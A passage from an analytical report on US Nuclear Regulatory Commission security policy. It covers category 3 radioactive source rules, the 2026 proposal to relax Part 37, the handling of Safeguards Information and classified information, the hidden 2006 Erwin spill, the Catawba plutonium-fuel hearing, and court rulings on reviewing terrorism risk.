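The same investigation also produced the best evidence for GAO's remedy. The investigators tried to buy material from abroad to test customs checks, and one foreign seller contacted the state regulator about the forged licence, though no American rule required it to. The state recognised the forgery and alerted the FBI. GAO then abandoned the purchase, so the seller lost a sale by checking.

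### Which harms count

NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft rule on licence checks and security visits in December 2022. In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two, with the fifth seat vacant, so the NRC never proposed the rule. The commission had also split two to two in 2009, over a staff recommendation to track category 3 sources. In June 2024 the staff told GAO they had no further plans for either measure. No rulemaking title on the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's September 2026 list mentions category 3 sources.

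The NRC and GAO disagree mainly about which harms a security rule should prevent. The NRC considers deaths within a few months of exposure and severe injuries that a large enough dose is certain to cause, but not economic losses or cancers that might appear years later. The National Nuclear Security Administration and the Department of Homeland Security agree with the NRC about who might attack and where sources are vulnerable, but they count economic and social damage too. Some of their programmes therefore protect category 3 sources that the NRC leaves under ordinary safety rules.

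The NRC reconsidered its position in 2004, again after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and again in 2012, but kept it each time. It argued that a dirty bomb was unlikely and that its rules already kept sources secure. It also said that including economic damage would be "a significant change" in the assumptions behind its safety and security work. In October 2024 a spokesman told The Washington Times (2024) that the policy had not changed.

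The NRC has reason to be cautious about counting every economic loss. It might then have to rethink its rules for reactors as well, and almost any amount of radioactive material could cause an expensive panic. But it has the power to consider such losses, because the Atomic Energy Act lets it make rules to "minimize danger to life or property". In 2010 it also joined the rest of a federal task force in endorsing a definition of a significant dirty bomb that included economic damage, though it later said it did not use this definition in its own regulations.

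The NRC's criteria are also poorly suited to dirty bombs. Experts whom GAO consulted in 2019 generally agreed that even a bomb containing a category 1 quantity of radioactive material was unlikely to cause early deaths or severe radiation injuries. A regulator that looks mainly for those harms will tend to conclude that a bomb with a category 3 quantity poses little risk, regardless of the damage it could do to a city's economy.

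The NRC's 2017 analysis had the same problem. It estimated the cost of tracking category 3 sources and licences but did not put a value on the benefits. GAO calculated from the NRC's figures that the most expensive option would cost about $27 million over ten years. If one attack would cost $24 billion, the system would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an attack in those ten years by a little over 0.1 percentage points. Nobody knows whether tracking would achieve that, and a careful thief might evade it. But the required reduction is so small that the NRC should at least have done the calculation. Making sellers call the regulator would probably cost less and would address the weakness that GAO exploited.

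A related dispute concerns sites that keep several category 3 sources together. The NRC counts them together only if breaking through a single barrier would give access to a category 2 amount. Some oil-industry sites held category 2 amounts in separately locked containers, so Part 37 did not apply. In 2014 GAO asked the NRC to reconsider this definition, and the NRC reviewed it but kept it. In 2019 GAO asked for stronger protection at such sites, and the NRC disagreed.

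By 2024 the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations on radioactive sources that GAO had made since 2012, while the other agencies had implemented nearly all of theirs. GAO then asked Congress to consider ordering the NRC to take economic damage into account, track category 3 sources and require licence checks.

### The April 2026 proposal

On 9 April 2026, the NRC proposed loosening Part 37 as part of its response to Executive Order 14300. The proposal would remove or relax several duties for holders of category 1 and 2 sources. The table gives the NRC's estimates for five of the changes, without discounting future savings.

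| Present duty | Proposal | Estimated saving over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Send the regulator a certificate that the official who approves access is trustworthy | Complete the certificate but do not send it | $24,000 |
| Reinvestigate people with access every ten years | Drop the requirement | $5.4 million |
| Train security staff every year | Every three years, or after significant changes | $70.9 million |
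| Contact the police every year | Every three years, or after changes that make the material more vulnerable | $1.2 million |
| Check weekly that category 2 material is present | Drop the requirement | $32.1 million |

The NRC would also drop its separate requirements for backup communications and for maintaining and testing security equipment. It would let licensees immobilise a vehicle carrying a source by removing the key, because most modern vehicles will not start without their own electronic key. This is sensible for such vehicles, but the NRC does not appear to limit the change to them.

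The American College of Radiology (ACR) supported less frequent police contact and an end to the weekly checks, arguing that hospitals already have good security and use their sources routinely. In *Right-Sizing Nuclear Materials Security*, the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, also backed the proposal's aim and many of its changes. ASTRO (2026), which represents radiation oncologists, wanted more flexibility but warned the NRC not to let current safety standards erode.

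Some of the NRC's reasons are weak. It introduced the weekly check to limit how long an insider's theft could go undetected, and it now wants to drop the check partly because people who use a source every day would soon notice if it disappeared. But under the present rule, using the source already counts as a check. The requirement therefore matters mostly for idle sources, which a thief could take without anyone noticing for some time.

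The case for ending reinvestigations is better, because the NRC says that none has led a licensee to withdraw anyone's access since the requirement took effect in 2013. But reinvestigations happen every ten years, so that record covers little more than one round. Without them, an official could still withdraw access after learning of an arrest, but would have one less way to learn of it. The NRC does not propose a substitute like the FBI arrest reports it wants to encourage at power plants.

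The NRC argues that licensees do not need a separate testing programme because they would notice and repair a broken alarm. They would notice a fault that sets off the alarm or shuts down the system, but they may not notice that a sensor has failed silently until an intruder walks past it.

Contacting the police less often would save very little, since the NRC assumes that the annual contact takes a manager two hours and costs $176. Police officers change jobs, and a hospital or radiography company without armed guards has nobody else to call, so the annual requirement seems well worth the money.

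The NRC took comments until 11 May. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, the agency plans to publish the final rule on 31 March 2027, four months after the executive order's deadline. State regulators oversee about four in five of the affected licensees, so the rule's effect will also depend on what the 40 agreement states do with their own rules.

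## Classified and safeguards information

The NRC has to get security details to thousands of people, most of them outside the government, and keep those details from everyone else. Guards at a nuclear plant, for example, need to know where the alarms are, who will come to help them and how soon, which an attacker would also want to know. To control this information, the NRC uses five categories of protected information.

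| Category | Legal basis | Example | Who may see it | Route to access | Penalty for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act | The design of a uranium centrifuge | People with a clearance and a need to know | Federal background investigation | Up to life in prison if the aim was to harm the United States or help another country |
| National Security Information | Executive Order 13526 | Intelligence on a terrorist group | People with a clearance and a need to know | Federal background investigation | Up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, for defence information |
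| Safeguards Information | Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act | A power plant's security plan | Guards, contractors, police and others with a need to know | FBI criminal record check and a background check, with exemptions for some officials | Civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation before inflation, and prison for wilful violations |
| Safeguards Information, modified handling | Section 147 | A research reactor's security plan | As above | As above | As above |
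| Official use only | No law of its own; the NRC relies on exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act | Licensing papers for a plant that makes naval fuel | NRC staff and others who need it for their work | The holder's decision | Discipline for employees, but no criminal penalty for breaching the label alone |

The first two categories are classified. Restricted Data covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and its use to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. The category dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which was, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. Congress defined Restricted Data by subject, so it can include a discovery that a private company makes with its own money. National Security Information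 covers other government secrets, such as intelligence and military plans, which officials classify under a president's order.

The penalties differ partly because they come from different laws. The U.S. Code has separate offences for communicating, receiving, tampering with and disclosing Restricted Data. No comparable set of offences covers all National Security Information, so prosecutors often rely on the Espionage Act of 1917, which concerns information about national defence.

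### Why Congress created Safeguards Information

In the 1970s a power plant's security plan did not fit well into either classified category. It described a private company's fences, guards and alarms, and most of the people who used it had no clearance. If the NRC had classified the plan, every guard, every contractor who installed a camera and every sheriff who might answer a call for help would have needed a federal background investigation, which can take months. But if the plan had no clear legal protection, an outsider might have obtained it through a lawsuit or a Freedom of Information Act request.

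Under section 146 of the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC can restrict the spread of information only where a law gives it that power. The agency therefore asked for a new law, and in 1979 it exchanged drafts with a House chairman. When a correspondent complained that security plans needed protection from theft and legal demands, the NRC replied that it had already requested legislation.

Congress passed section 147 in June 1980. It covers detailed security measures, accounting procedures for nuclear material, and the location of equipment vital to a plant's safety. The NRC may protect such details only if their release could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. Even then, it must apply "the minimum restrictions needed".

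Congress added other limits. The NRC cannot use the Act to hide the routes and quantities of nuclear shipments, although its rules protect shipment schedules for a time. It cannot use section 147 to withhold information from the responsible committees of Congress, and a court can review its decisions. When it issues a new secrecy rule or order, it must explain to Congress why the restriction is no broader than necessary and present alternatives.

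The law originally also required a quarterly report on how the NRC was using this power, which gave Congress a regular check on the agency's secrecy. That requirement ended in May 2000, 16 months before the September 11 attacks led the NRC to withhold much more.

The penalties apply to anyone who breaks these NRC rules, whether or not they work for a licensee. The civil penalty is up to $100,000 per violation under 42 U.S.C. § 2282, and a wilful violation is a crime.

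### Need to know and trustworthiness

As of July 2026, the main requirements are in eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*. They cover security plans, alarm layouts, patrol schedules, duress codes, the size and arrival times of response forces, and the unclassified details of the design basis threat.

Anyone who wants access must need the particular information for a job and must be trustworthy. The FBI checks the person's criminal record, and a background check or another method the NRC has approved must show that the person is reliable. Some people, such as members of Congress and police officers, are exempt from the checks because of their positions, but they still need a reason to see the information.

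Each test makes up for a weakness in the other. A background check covers past behaviour and may miss somebody who becomes disloyal later, but that person can do less damage if they have seen only the parts of the plan that their job requires. Limiting access also helps prevent accidental loss, because even an honest engineer can lose a copy of a patrol schedule they didn't need.

The need-to-know test is the harder one to apply well. In 1975, for example, the NRC engineer James Conran could not get the files on Apollo. The presiding officer in a licensing hearing can now settle disputes over need to know, but an engineer in Conran's position would not have that option outside a hearing.

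An NRC provision reproduced in the eCFR presumes that federal, state, tribal and local police have good enough procedures for protecting information. This is practical because the NRC does not regulate police departments, and a sheriff needs to see the security plan to prepare to help. But a small department may have little experience of protecting such documents, and the presumption means that nobody has to check its procedures beforehand.

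#### Locks, envelopes and computers

Safeguards Information must stay under the control of an authorised person or in a locked security container. Each page carries a marking at the top and bottom. A sender must put a document in two sealed envelopes, the outer one showing nothing about the contents, but can then use ordinary first-class mail or a courier that tracks its parcels.

The rules for electronic copies are much stricter. A licensee generally has to use a "stand-alone" computer, one with no connection to a network that unauthorised people can reach. Unless the computer is kept in a locked container, the user must start it from a removable drive and lock the drive away after work. Anyone discussing the information by telephone normally needs a secure device that the NRC has approved.

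The lighter "modified handling" version applies mainly to research reactors with smaller or less dangerous amounts of special nuclear material. The NRC proposed the category in February 2005 (NRC 2006) and adopted it in *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008). People must pass the same two tests, but they can keep papers in a locked drawer and use an ordinary office computer with a password or encryption. They can also send files over a network using commercial encryption validated by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's technical standards agency (eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information—Modified Handling*).

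### Classified material at a private plant

Some licensees need classified information to operate. Urenco USA enriches uranium near Eunice, New Mexico, in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the useful uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. A country could use similar machines to make uranium for bombs, so much of the design is classified as Restricted Data. The government therefore has to let Urenco USA, a private company with a European parent, hold nuclear secrets.

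The NRC regulates such arrangements under 10 CFR Part 95. In outline, a company has to do the following:

1. It applies for a "facility security clearance" and discloses any foreign ownership, control or influence. If foreign owners could reach the secrets, the company has to agree to measures that prevent it.
2. It writes a plan for storing, using, copying and destroying classified material, and the NRC reviews whether the site is ready.
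3. Its key managers obtain personal clearances, as do the employees who will work with the material.
4. An employee with a clearance still sees only what the job requires. As eCFR defines it, an authorised holder of the information makes that decision.

At an enrichment plant, this means two technicians can work in the same building with different access. One may maintain the centrifuges, while the other handles cylinders of uranium and never needs to see how the centrifuges work.

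Part 95 is the NRC's portion of the National Industrial Security Program, which sets common rules for private companies that hold classified information. Five "cognizant security agencies" supervise these companies: the NRC, the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NRC is much smaller than most of the others, but it can approve and inspect a company's security arrangements itself, without sending the licensee to the Defense Department for permission.

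The common rules are in a manual that the government turned into a regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, in February 2021. Companies that the NRC has cleared must follow both the manual and Part 95. The two overlap and sometimes conflict, which is one reason the NRC now wants to change Part 95.

### Documents removed after 2001

In October 2001 the NRC took its whole website offline, then gradually restored the pages its staff considered safe. In August 2004 it stopped publishing the results of security inspections at power plants. Two months later it temporarily closed its online document library while staff looked for material that might help an attacker.

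The NRC had good reason to search its website, since it had published many documents before anyone thought terrorists were likely to read them. But removing documents wholesale also kept information from the public. Someone who lived near a plant, for example, could no longer find out whether inspectors had discovered a problem with its guards.

The agency later made some of this information public again. It began to publish the cover letters of security inspection reports, which show whether inspectors found a problem but leave out the details. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 also required a yearly report to Congress with a public version, so outsiders know how many mock attacks went badly in 2025.

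The present rules allow somewhat more disclosure. The NRC must protect the details of any weakness that a plant has not yet fixed. After the repair it may release them, but it must first consider, among other things, whether similar plants could have the same weakness. This is sensible, because another plant may have the same faulty gate and not have repaired it. But it also gives the NRC an easy reason to keep old findings secret, since many plants use similar equipment.

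### The hidden spill at Erwin

The NRC withheld much more about the two plants that made fuel for the Navy. In 2004 the Energy Department's Office of Naval Reactors looked through the NRC's website and found what it considered protected information about Nuclear Fuel Services of Erwin, Tennessee. In response, the NRC sealed every document about that company and about BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

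More than 1,740 documents disappeared from the public archive, according to CBS News. They included the plant's safety records and other papers unrelated to its naval work (Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium spill hidden from public because of NRC policy*). The NRC marked the policy that kept these documents from the public "official use only", so outsiders could not read it either.

On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked from a transfer line at Erwin. It ran into a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves, and from there onto the floor. Some of it pooled near an elevator shaft. If enough of it collects in a compact shape, the solution can start a chain reaction and release a burst of radiation that kills people nearby. Nobody was hurt, but the factory closed for seven months, according to the Center for Effective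 Government's *NRC to Release Documents on Spill*.

The NRC investigated and changed the terms of the company's licence. Members of the public had 20 days to ask for a hearing on the change, but nobody did, because the notice of this right was also marked "official use only" (Physics Today's *Secrecy shrouds accident at nuclear plant*). The secrecy therefore denied people in Erwin the use of a legal right as well as information about their own safety.

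The spill became public because a separate law requires the NRC to tell Congress every year about "abnormal occurrences", events that matter for public health or safety. The NRC's report for fiscal year 2006 appeared in the Federal Register, where World Nuclear News found the account of the spill that it covered in *Military event revealed after over a year*. The commissioners had taken a special vote to name the plant despite the secrecy policy. According to Physics Today, even Congress would not have learned which factory was involved without Commissioner Gregory Jaczko.

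The press reported the spill in May 2007, 14 months after it happened, and Congress then directed the NRC to review the policy, according to Facing South's *More revelations about Nuclear Fuel Services Inc* (2007). On 19 July the agency released documents, including the order that had changed the company's licence. On 31 August a memorandum directed the release of documents on both plants that contained no Safeguards Information.

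The Navy's concern was legitimate, since a foreign government would like to know how American submarine fuel is made. But it did not justify hiding everything about two factories. When the NRC published the order, it acknowledged that the document it had withheld "does not identify current security issues" (NRC, 2007). The staff could have reviewed the 1,740 documents one by one. At an hour each, that would have taken one person about a year.

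The lowest of the five categories caused this failure. Section 147 would have required the NRC to connect each restriction to a greater risk of theft or sabotage, and a spill on a factory floor would probably not have met that test. The agency could apply "official use only" with far less justification. Courts could still review a refusal to release a document under the Freedom of Information Act, but a resident first had to know there was something to ask for.

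The NRC has since planned to replace its own labels with "controlled unclassified information", a category used across the federal government. Its staff sent the commissioners a final rule in December 2021 and expected to make the switch by October 2022, according to Mondaq's *SUNSI You Later*. The government-wide system is better in one respect, because a law, regulation or general policy must support each kind of restriction. But the change to the NRC's hearing rules mostly replaced one name with another, and a new name would not stop officials from marking too many documents.

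### The 2026 proposals

The NRC's security proposal of June 2026 would change the rules for handling both classified information and Safeguards Information. The changes for classified information are simpler. The NRC would delete eight sections of Part 95 that repeat the industrial security manual, and refer companies to the manual for most other procedures. Companies would no longer have to resubmit their security plans every five years, but they would still have to report an actual or suspected loss of classified information within an hour of discovering it and send a written account within 48 hours.

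This seems reasonable, because the manual already binds the same companies, and contradictory rules can cause mistakes. The NRC made a similar effort in *Conformance to National Policies for Access to and Protection of Classified Information* (1998), but the rules have since diverged again. Referring to the manual should prevent this. Ending the monthly logs is the only questionable saving, since a series of small lapses can signal a problem that no single report would show.

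#### Encrypted calls

The NRC would also let people discuss Safeguards Information over commercial digital technology without first getting the agency's approval for the technology, as long as its encryption meets a federal standard, FIPS 140. Draft guidance includes precautions such as turning off recording and automatic transcription, and making the call where only authorised people can hear.

Good commercial encryption is hard to break, and a guard manager who can easily make a secure call is less likely to make an insecure one. But the wording is too loose, because the NRC would accept encryption that is either "compliant with" the standard or "validated against" it. Validation involves testing by an independent laboratory, while a seller can claim compliance on its own. Research reactors already need a validated product to send less sensitive files over a network, so it would be odd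 to accept less for a conversation about a power plant.

#### Networked computers

The other change would let people view Safeguards Information on networked computers. The documents would stay on a protected central system, and users would see an image of them through a "virtual desktop" or a "thin client", a simple terminal that relies on the central system for storage and computing. The central system would have to follow NIST's security controls for controlled unclassified information and prevent users from saving documents on unapproved machines.

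This would help companies that design new reactors, whose engineers may work in several cities. Each engineer now has to go to a stand-alone computer to read the details of the threat standard. The current rules are also inconsistent, since a company can mail a security plan in two envelopes but cannot display it on a well-protected network.

But a hacker who gets into the central system of a network might take the security plans of many plants without anyone noticing, whereas a thief who steals an envelope gets only one document. Keeping files off the user's computer does not remove the danger, because malicious software on that computer could still capture the screen.

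#### Which attackers matter

NRC (2005) explained that the protections for Safeguards Information are closer to those for classified material than to those for other sensitive unclassified information, and the agency kept that approach in its 2008 rule. The NRC has since changed its position, arguing that the present restrictions do not match the information's unclassified status or the threat standard's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors".

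The argument about non-state attackers is weak because the threat standard describes who might assault a plant, and someone else could steal the plan. A foreign intelligence service could take it and pass it to a terrorist group, or a criminal could sell it. The test under Section 147 is whether disclosure would make theft or sabotage more likely, regardless of who first obtained the information.

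The NRC's other reasons for allowing a networked system are better. Safeguards Information is less sensitive than a weapon design, computer security has improved since 2008, and people are tempted to work around rules that are too awkward. But the system should be able to withstand capable hackers. The NRC proposes only NIST's basic set of security controls, SP 800-171, although NIST has a stronger set, SP 800-172, for important unclassified information that such hackers are likely to pursue. The NRC could require the stronger set for any system that holds the plans of several plants, and reactor designers would still not have to go to a locked room.

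## Rulemaking, hearings and courts when the evidence is secret

Anyone can normally comment on a proposed NRC rule, and people whom a licence might affect can ask for a hearing. Those who lose at a hearing or object to a final rule can go to a federal appeals court. The NRC must also seek advice on certain reactor applications from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of technical experts that Congress wrote into law in 1957.

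Secrecy affects each of these checks differently. When the NRC revised the design basis threat in 2007, commenters could dispute its public wording but not its secret details. Judges can read secret papers, but they mostly ask whether the agency had a rational explanation, and they are reluctant to second-guess its view of a threat. Secrecy should hinder the advisory committee least, because the government can give its members clearances.

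Secrecy does the most harm in a licensing hearing, where outsiders are supposed to test the evidence. To get a hearing, a group has to show that the licence could affect its members and submit "contentions", specific objections that raise a genuine dispute with the application. A licensing board of three administrative judges hears the case, and the commissioners can review its decisions. The NRC's staff also take part, often on the licensee's side, because by then they have usually reviewed the application and found it acceptable.

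### Plutonium fuel at Catawba

In February 2003 Duke Energy asked the NRC for permission to test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium at its Catawba plant in South Carolina. The United States and Russia were planning to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium, and the American plan was to mix it with uranium and burn it in commercial reactors. The four assemblies together held a Category I quantity of bomb-usable material. After a while in the reactor, they would be too radioactive to steal easily, so the security dispute was about the period between delivery and loading.

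Duke offered some extra security for that period but asked for exemptions from several Category I requirements, including those on worker clearances, searches, barriers and a tactical response team. In August 2003, the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League (BREDL), a citizens' group, asked for a hearing. Its lawyer was Diane Curran and its expert was Edwin Lyman, the critic of the NRC's mock attacks.

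#### What the group's expert could read

Curran and Lyman already had higher clearances than they needed for Safeguards Information, the unclassified security information that the law bars from public release. In December 2003 the board issued a protective order, and the two read Duke's security plan for the plutonium fuel. They then asked for the orders the NRC had sent to Catawba in 2003, including the one with the new threat standard, and the accompanying guidance. BREDL argued that without these documents it would have to make a "sheer guess" about the standard Duke had to meet.

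The board agreed on 29 January 2004, though its ruling did not cover classified documents. Less than three weeks later the commissioners overruled it. They accepted that Curran and Lyman were trustworthy, but held that they had a "need to know" only if the information was indispensable to their case, and that wanting it for context was not enough (NRC 2004). The staff did not intend to measure Duke's plan against the 2003 orders, and everyone could assume that Catawba would obey those orders anyway. The hearing was about how much extra protection the plutonium needed, and BREDL had already seen what Duke proposed. The commissioners added that every additional reader makes an accidental leak more likely, whatever that person's clearance.

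The commissioners had good reason to stop a case about four fuel assemblies from turning into a review of all the security measures since September 11, 2001. But it is hard to judge whether an addition to a plant's defences is large enough without knowing what the existing defences can withstand. Many guards, managers and contractors already used such papers, so letting two cleared people read them under a protective order would have added very little to the existing risk.

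The commissioners also told licensing boards to give "considerable deference" to the staff's decisions on need to know. The staff know the documents best, but they were a party to the case and had opposed BREDL's request, so boards had to defer to one party about what its opponent could read.

The board had also tried to let Curran and Lyman into a closed meeting between Duke and the staff about the security plan. The staff cancelled the meeting, and the commissioners ruled that boards have no authority over the staff's reviews.

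#### Which threat standard applied

BREDL submitted five security contentions in March 2004. In the first, it argued that Duke should have to meet the tougher threat standard the NRC had imposed by order on the country's two Category I fuel plants. The board asked the commissioners whether it could hear this argument, and they ruled in July that it could not. NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) explained that an order binds only the licensees it names and does not change the regulation for anyone else.

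They also thought the plutonium at Catawba would be much harder to use than the material at the fuel plants. Each assembly was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and less than 6 percent of the fuel's weight was plutonium. Thieves would need a large quantity of the fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough plutonium for a bomb.

The legal reasoning was orthodox, and the commissioners later said that nobody really disputed the physical facts. But the result was awkward because the board had to judge Duke's plan for preventing theft against an older public regulation, which the NRC had found insufficient for the only two other sites with such material. Because the NRC had tightened the standard through secret orders, an outsider could neither read the new version nor rely on it in a hearing. The commissioners pointed out that BREDL could have asked them to waive the old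 regulation because of special circumstances, but had not done so.

The board rejected three of the other contentions and admitted the fifth, in which BREDL argued that Duke had not shown that the exemptions were safe.

#### A judgment before the hearing?

In October 2004 the commissioners again overruled the board, this time to keep two classified documents from BREDL. The documents were apparently guidance for Category I plants that the NRC's staff had sent to Duke Engineering & Services in 2000. The commissioners said the guidance was irrelevant because there was "no rational reason" for Catawba to have a significantly different level of security than it already had.

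BREDL protested that the commissioners had decided the main question before anyone had heard the evidence. They denied this in December in a second NRC *Memorandum and Order* (2004). In a footnote, they had left the board to decide whether Duke's specific measures were adequate, and they said that settling a dispute over access sometimes means touching on the merits.

That is true, but it is also a serious problem with such disputes. To explain why BREDL could not read about the threat, the commissioners had to say in advance that the threat was small, even though they would hear any final appeal.

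#### The closed hearing

The board heard the security case in private from 11 to 14 January 2005. Even Zeller, who spoke for BREDL in public, could not attend, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fight over Duke Energy Fuel Test Pits Security, Disclosure*. Duke's project manager, Steve Nesbit, was unsympathetic to complaints about access, saying, "When they have no case they're going to complain about the process".

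BREDL had a case, and some of it appears in the redacted version of the NRC Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Final Partial Initial Decision* (2005). One dispute was about how attractive the fuel would be to a thief. The staff relied on an Energy Department manual that would have put the assemblies in a lower security category. Lyman disagreed, and after the hearing BREDL produced a speech in which Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham said he had ordered a review of ways to create an elite guard force for sites in either category. The board admitted the speech over objections from Duke and the staff, but gave little weight to the department's categories.

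BREDL did better with an argument that rested on the public wording of the threat standard and needed no secret documents. For theft, the standard then described a "small group" with "the ability to operate as two or more teams". Duke and the staff argued that a licensee had to prepare only for two teams, while BREDL argued that it had to prepare for at least three. The board agreed with BREDL that a licensee could not simply choose the easier threat, and held that Duke had to be ready both for two teams and for more than two.

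The board approved the exemptions on 10 March 2005, subject to four conditions. Duke had to:

- tighten a security procedure that applied to everyone, including guards (the details are blacked out)
- run exercises, including a mock attack, to show that it could stop a theft
- continuously monitor a particular part of the plant until the fuel was in the reactor
- finish its written procedures, including those for working with the police, and make sure that all armed responders were dedicated to protecting the fuel.

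The staff had issued Duke's licence amendment a week earlier. NRC procedures let them do so during a hearing if they find that the change poses no significant hazard.

Nobody appealed against the board's decision, but the commissioners reviewed it on their own initiative. In NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2005), issued in June, they disapproved all four conditions, even though Duke had already met them. They thought that the board had overestimated how attractive the fuel was to terrorists, and that Duke had shown its guards could defeat both attacks BREDL had described. They also told boards to refer future questions about the meaning of the threat standard to the commissioners. They criticised "needless speculation and misinterpretation", but never explained what "two or more teams" meant.

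Outsiders cannot tell whether the board or the commissioners judged the evidence better, because most of it remains secret. BREDL still achieved something, since Duke carried out the exercises and the other measures. But this took more than 18 months and required a lawyer and an expert with clearances. The board listed 20 of its rulings on access to documents and related disputes. Duke had ended the test by November 2009, according to *Termination of Plutonium Fuel (MOX) Test by Duke Energy Impacts MOX Use* (2009), a letter from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, which called the test a failure.

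### The military exemption of 1980

Outsiders got a hearing at Catawba, though not all the documents, but they lost the right to a formal hearing at Erwin, the Tennessee fuel plant where some uranium was unaccounted for in 1979. On 6 February 1980, when the NRC was changing the plant's licence, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) asked for a formal hearing, which works much like a trial, with sworn evidence and cross-examination.

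The plant made fuel for the Navy, and the NRC had never held a hearing that involved military functions. The NRC considered whether a "legislative type" hearing would serve the public better, since the case might involve sensitive issues and basic policy questions. At such a hearing, people generally submit statements but do not cross-examine witnesses. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, exempts military and foreign affairs functions from its formal hearing requirements. The NRC wrote the same exemption into its own rules.

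The commissioners approved the change by three votes to two, according to the transcript of their meeting. Chairman John Ahearne, Richard Kennedy and Joseph Hendrie voted for it, and Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford voted against it. Although a single request had prompted the change, the exemption covered any case involving military or foreign affairs functions. According to NRDC, the NRC issued the rule on 3 July without first asking for public comment, even though the rule reduced the public's right to a hearing.

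NRDC sued over the lesser hearing. In a summary of the lawsuits, NRC staff noted that the group had not tried to stop the plant from operating, so the case should not threaten the Navy's fuel supply. At least for Erwin, this weakens the NRC's argument that it needed the exemption to keep hearings from delaying military work. Secrecy was not enough to justify the exemption either, because Catawba later showed that a board can hold a trial-like hearing in private with cleared representatives. The NRC reconsidered the exemption in 1981 but kept a version of it when it rewrote its hearing procedures in 2004.

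### Terrorism in the courts

#### Environmental reviews

After September 11, several groups tried to raise the issue of terrorism under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. In February 2002 the commissioners asked the parties in several licensing cases whether this duty covered terrorist attacks. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, responded with its *Brief in Response to CLI-02-06 Regarding Admissibility of NEPA Issues* (2002) in a case about renewing the licences of Catawba and another Duke plant. In December the commissioners decided that the Act did not require them to study terrorism.

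They argued that an attack was too remote from the NRC's decision to license a plant, and that an analysis would be meaningless because nobody could calculate the likelihood of an attack. They also argued that the Act did not require agencies to study the worst case, and that a public environmental review was the wrong place to discuss sensitive security matters.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected all four reasons in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006). A local group had opposed a storage facility for spent fuel at California's Diablo Canyon plant. The court thought it was inconsistent for the NRC to call an attack too remote to study while working hard to defend plants against one. It said the agency could describe the risk in words if it could not put a number on it, and that the group had not asked for a worst-case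 study. On secrecy, the court relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision that an agency may have to carry out an environmental analysis even if it cannot publish it. It added that the public could submit information to the NRC without receiving any secrets.

The ruling required the NRC to do the analysis, but outsiders still could not examine all of it. In 2007 the staff concluded that an attack on the storage site would have no significant environmental effect, and withheld the sensitive parts of their work. The group asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could see those parts. The NRC refused, and in 2011 the same court upheld the refusal.

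The Third Circuit disagreed with the 2006 ruling in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009). The state wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack before renewing the Oyster Creek plant's licence. The court held that the Act covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to an agency's decision, a test the Supreme Court had compared to the rules on liability for negligence. It reasoned that renewing a licence would not cause an attack, because a terrorist would still have to commit a crime and get past the agencies that protect American airspace, which the NRC does not control.

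The court also had a narrower reason. The NRC had already concluded in a general study that sabotage would do no more damage than the severe accidents it had considered, and New Jersey had not shown why that conclusion was wrong for Oyster Creek.

The Third Circuit's argument about causes is stronger for aircraft than for other attacks. The NRC doesn't control the airspace, but it decides how well a plant must defend itself against a truck bomb or an armed group, so it can hardly treat those attacks as somebody else's responsibility. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. The NRC has followed the 2006 ruling only for sites within the Ninth Circuit, so whether it studies terrorism in an environmental review has depended on where the plant is.

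#### The threat standard

The Ninth Circuit was much more deferential in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), in which campaigners challenged the NRC's decision to leave aircraft out of the threat standard. Congress had told the NRC to consider air attacks, and the court accepted that the agency had done so. The court also found that the NRC had divided the work reasonably between plants and other federal agencies, and it would not replace the NRC's judgment about adequate protection with its own.

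The two Ninth Circuit decisions are consistent. In the 2006 case, the NRC had refused to study a subject, and judges could assess its reasons without knowing any secrets. In the 2009 case, it had studied the subject and decided that private guards did not have to defend against aircraft. To overrule it, the court would have had to reject the agency's technical judgment, which rested partly on engineering studies the public could not see. The 2009 ruling therefore shows that the NRC's explanation was legally sufficient, but it is weak evidence that the plants were safe from an airliner.

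### The changes of autumn 2026

#### Faster hearings

On 3 November 2026 the NRC published new rules for contested hearings, which apply to cases it announces from 3 December. It expects to finish most cases in about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six, according to the National Law Review. Boards must rule on contentions by set deadlines, which they may extend only in extraordinary circumstances. The NRC dropped two proposals that would have made hearings harder for citizens' groups. One would have limited representation by non-lawyers, and the other would have made petitioners argue the merits of a contention before the board had admitted it.

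Shorter hearings are not bad in themselves, and a dispute about four fuel assemblies should not have taken more than 18 months. But much of the delay at Catawba came from arguments about secret documents, and the commissioners prolonged those arguments by overruling the board. If boards do not treat such a dispute as an extraordinary circumstance, a licensee or the staff could gain by resisting disclosure until time runs short. After a set date, anyone raising a new issue will have to meet the demanding test for reopening a closed record, which could penalise a group that gets a crucial document late.

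Petitioners must now also identify the legal requirement behind each contention. This is reasonable when the requirement is public, but in a security case its details may be in an order the petitioner cannot read, as BREDL complained in 2004.

#### The technical committee

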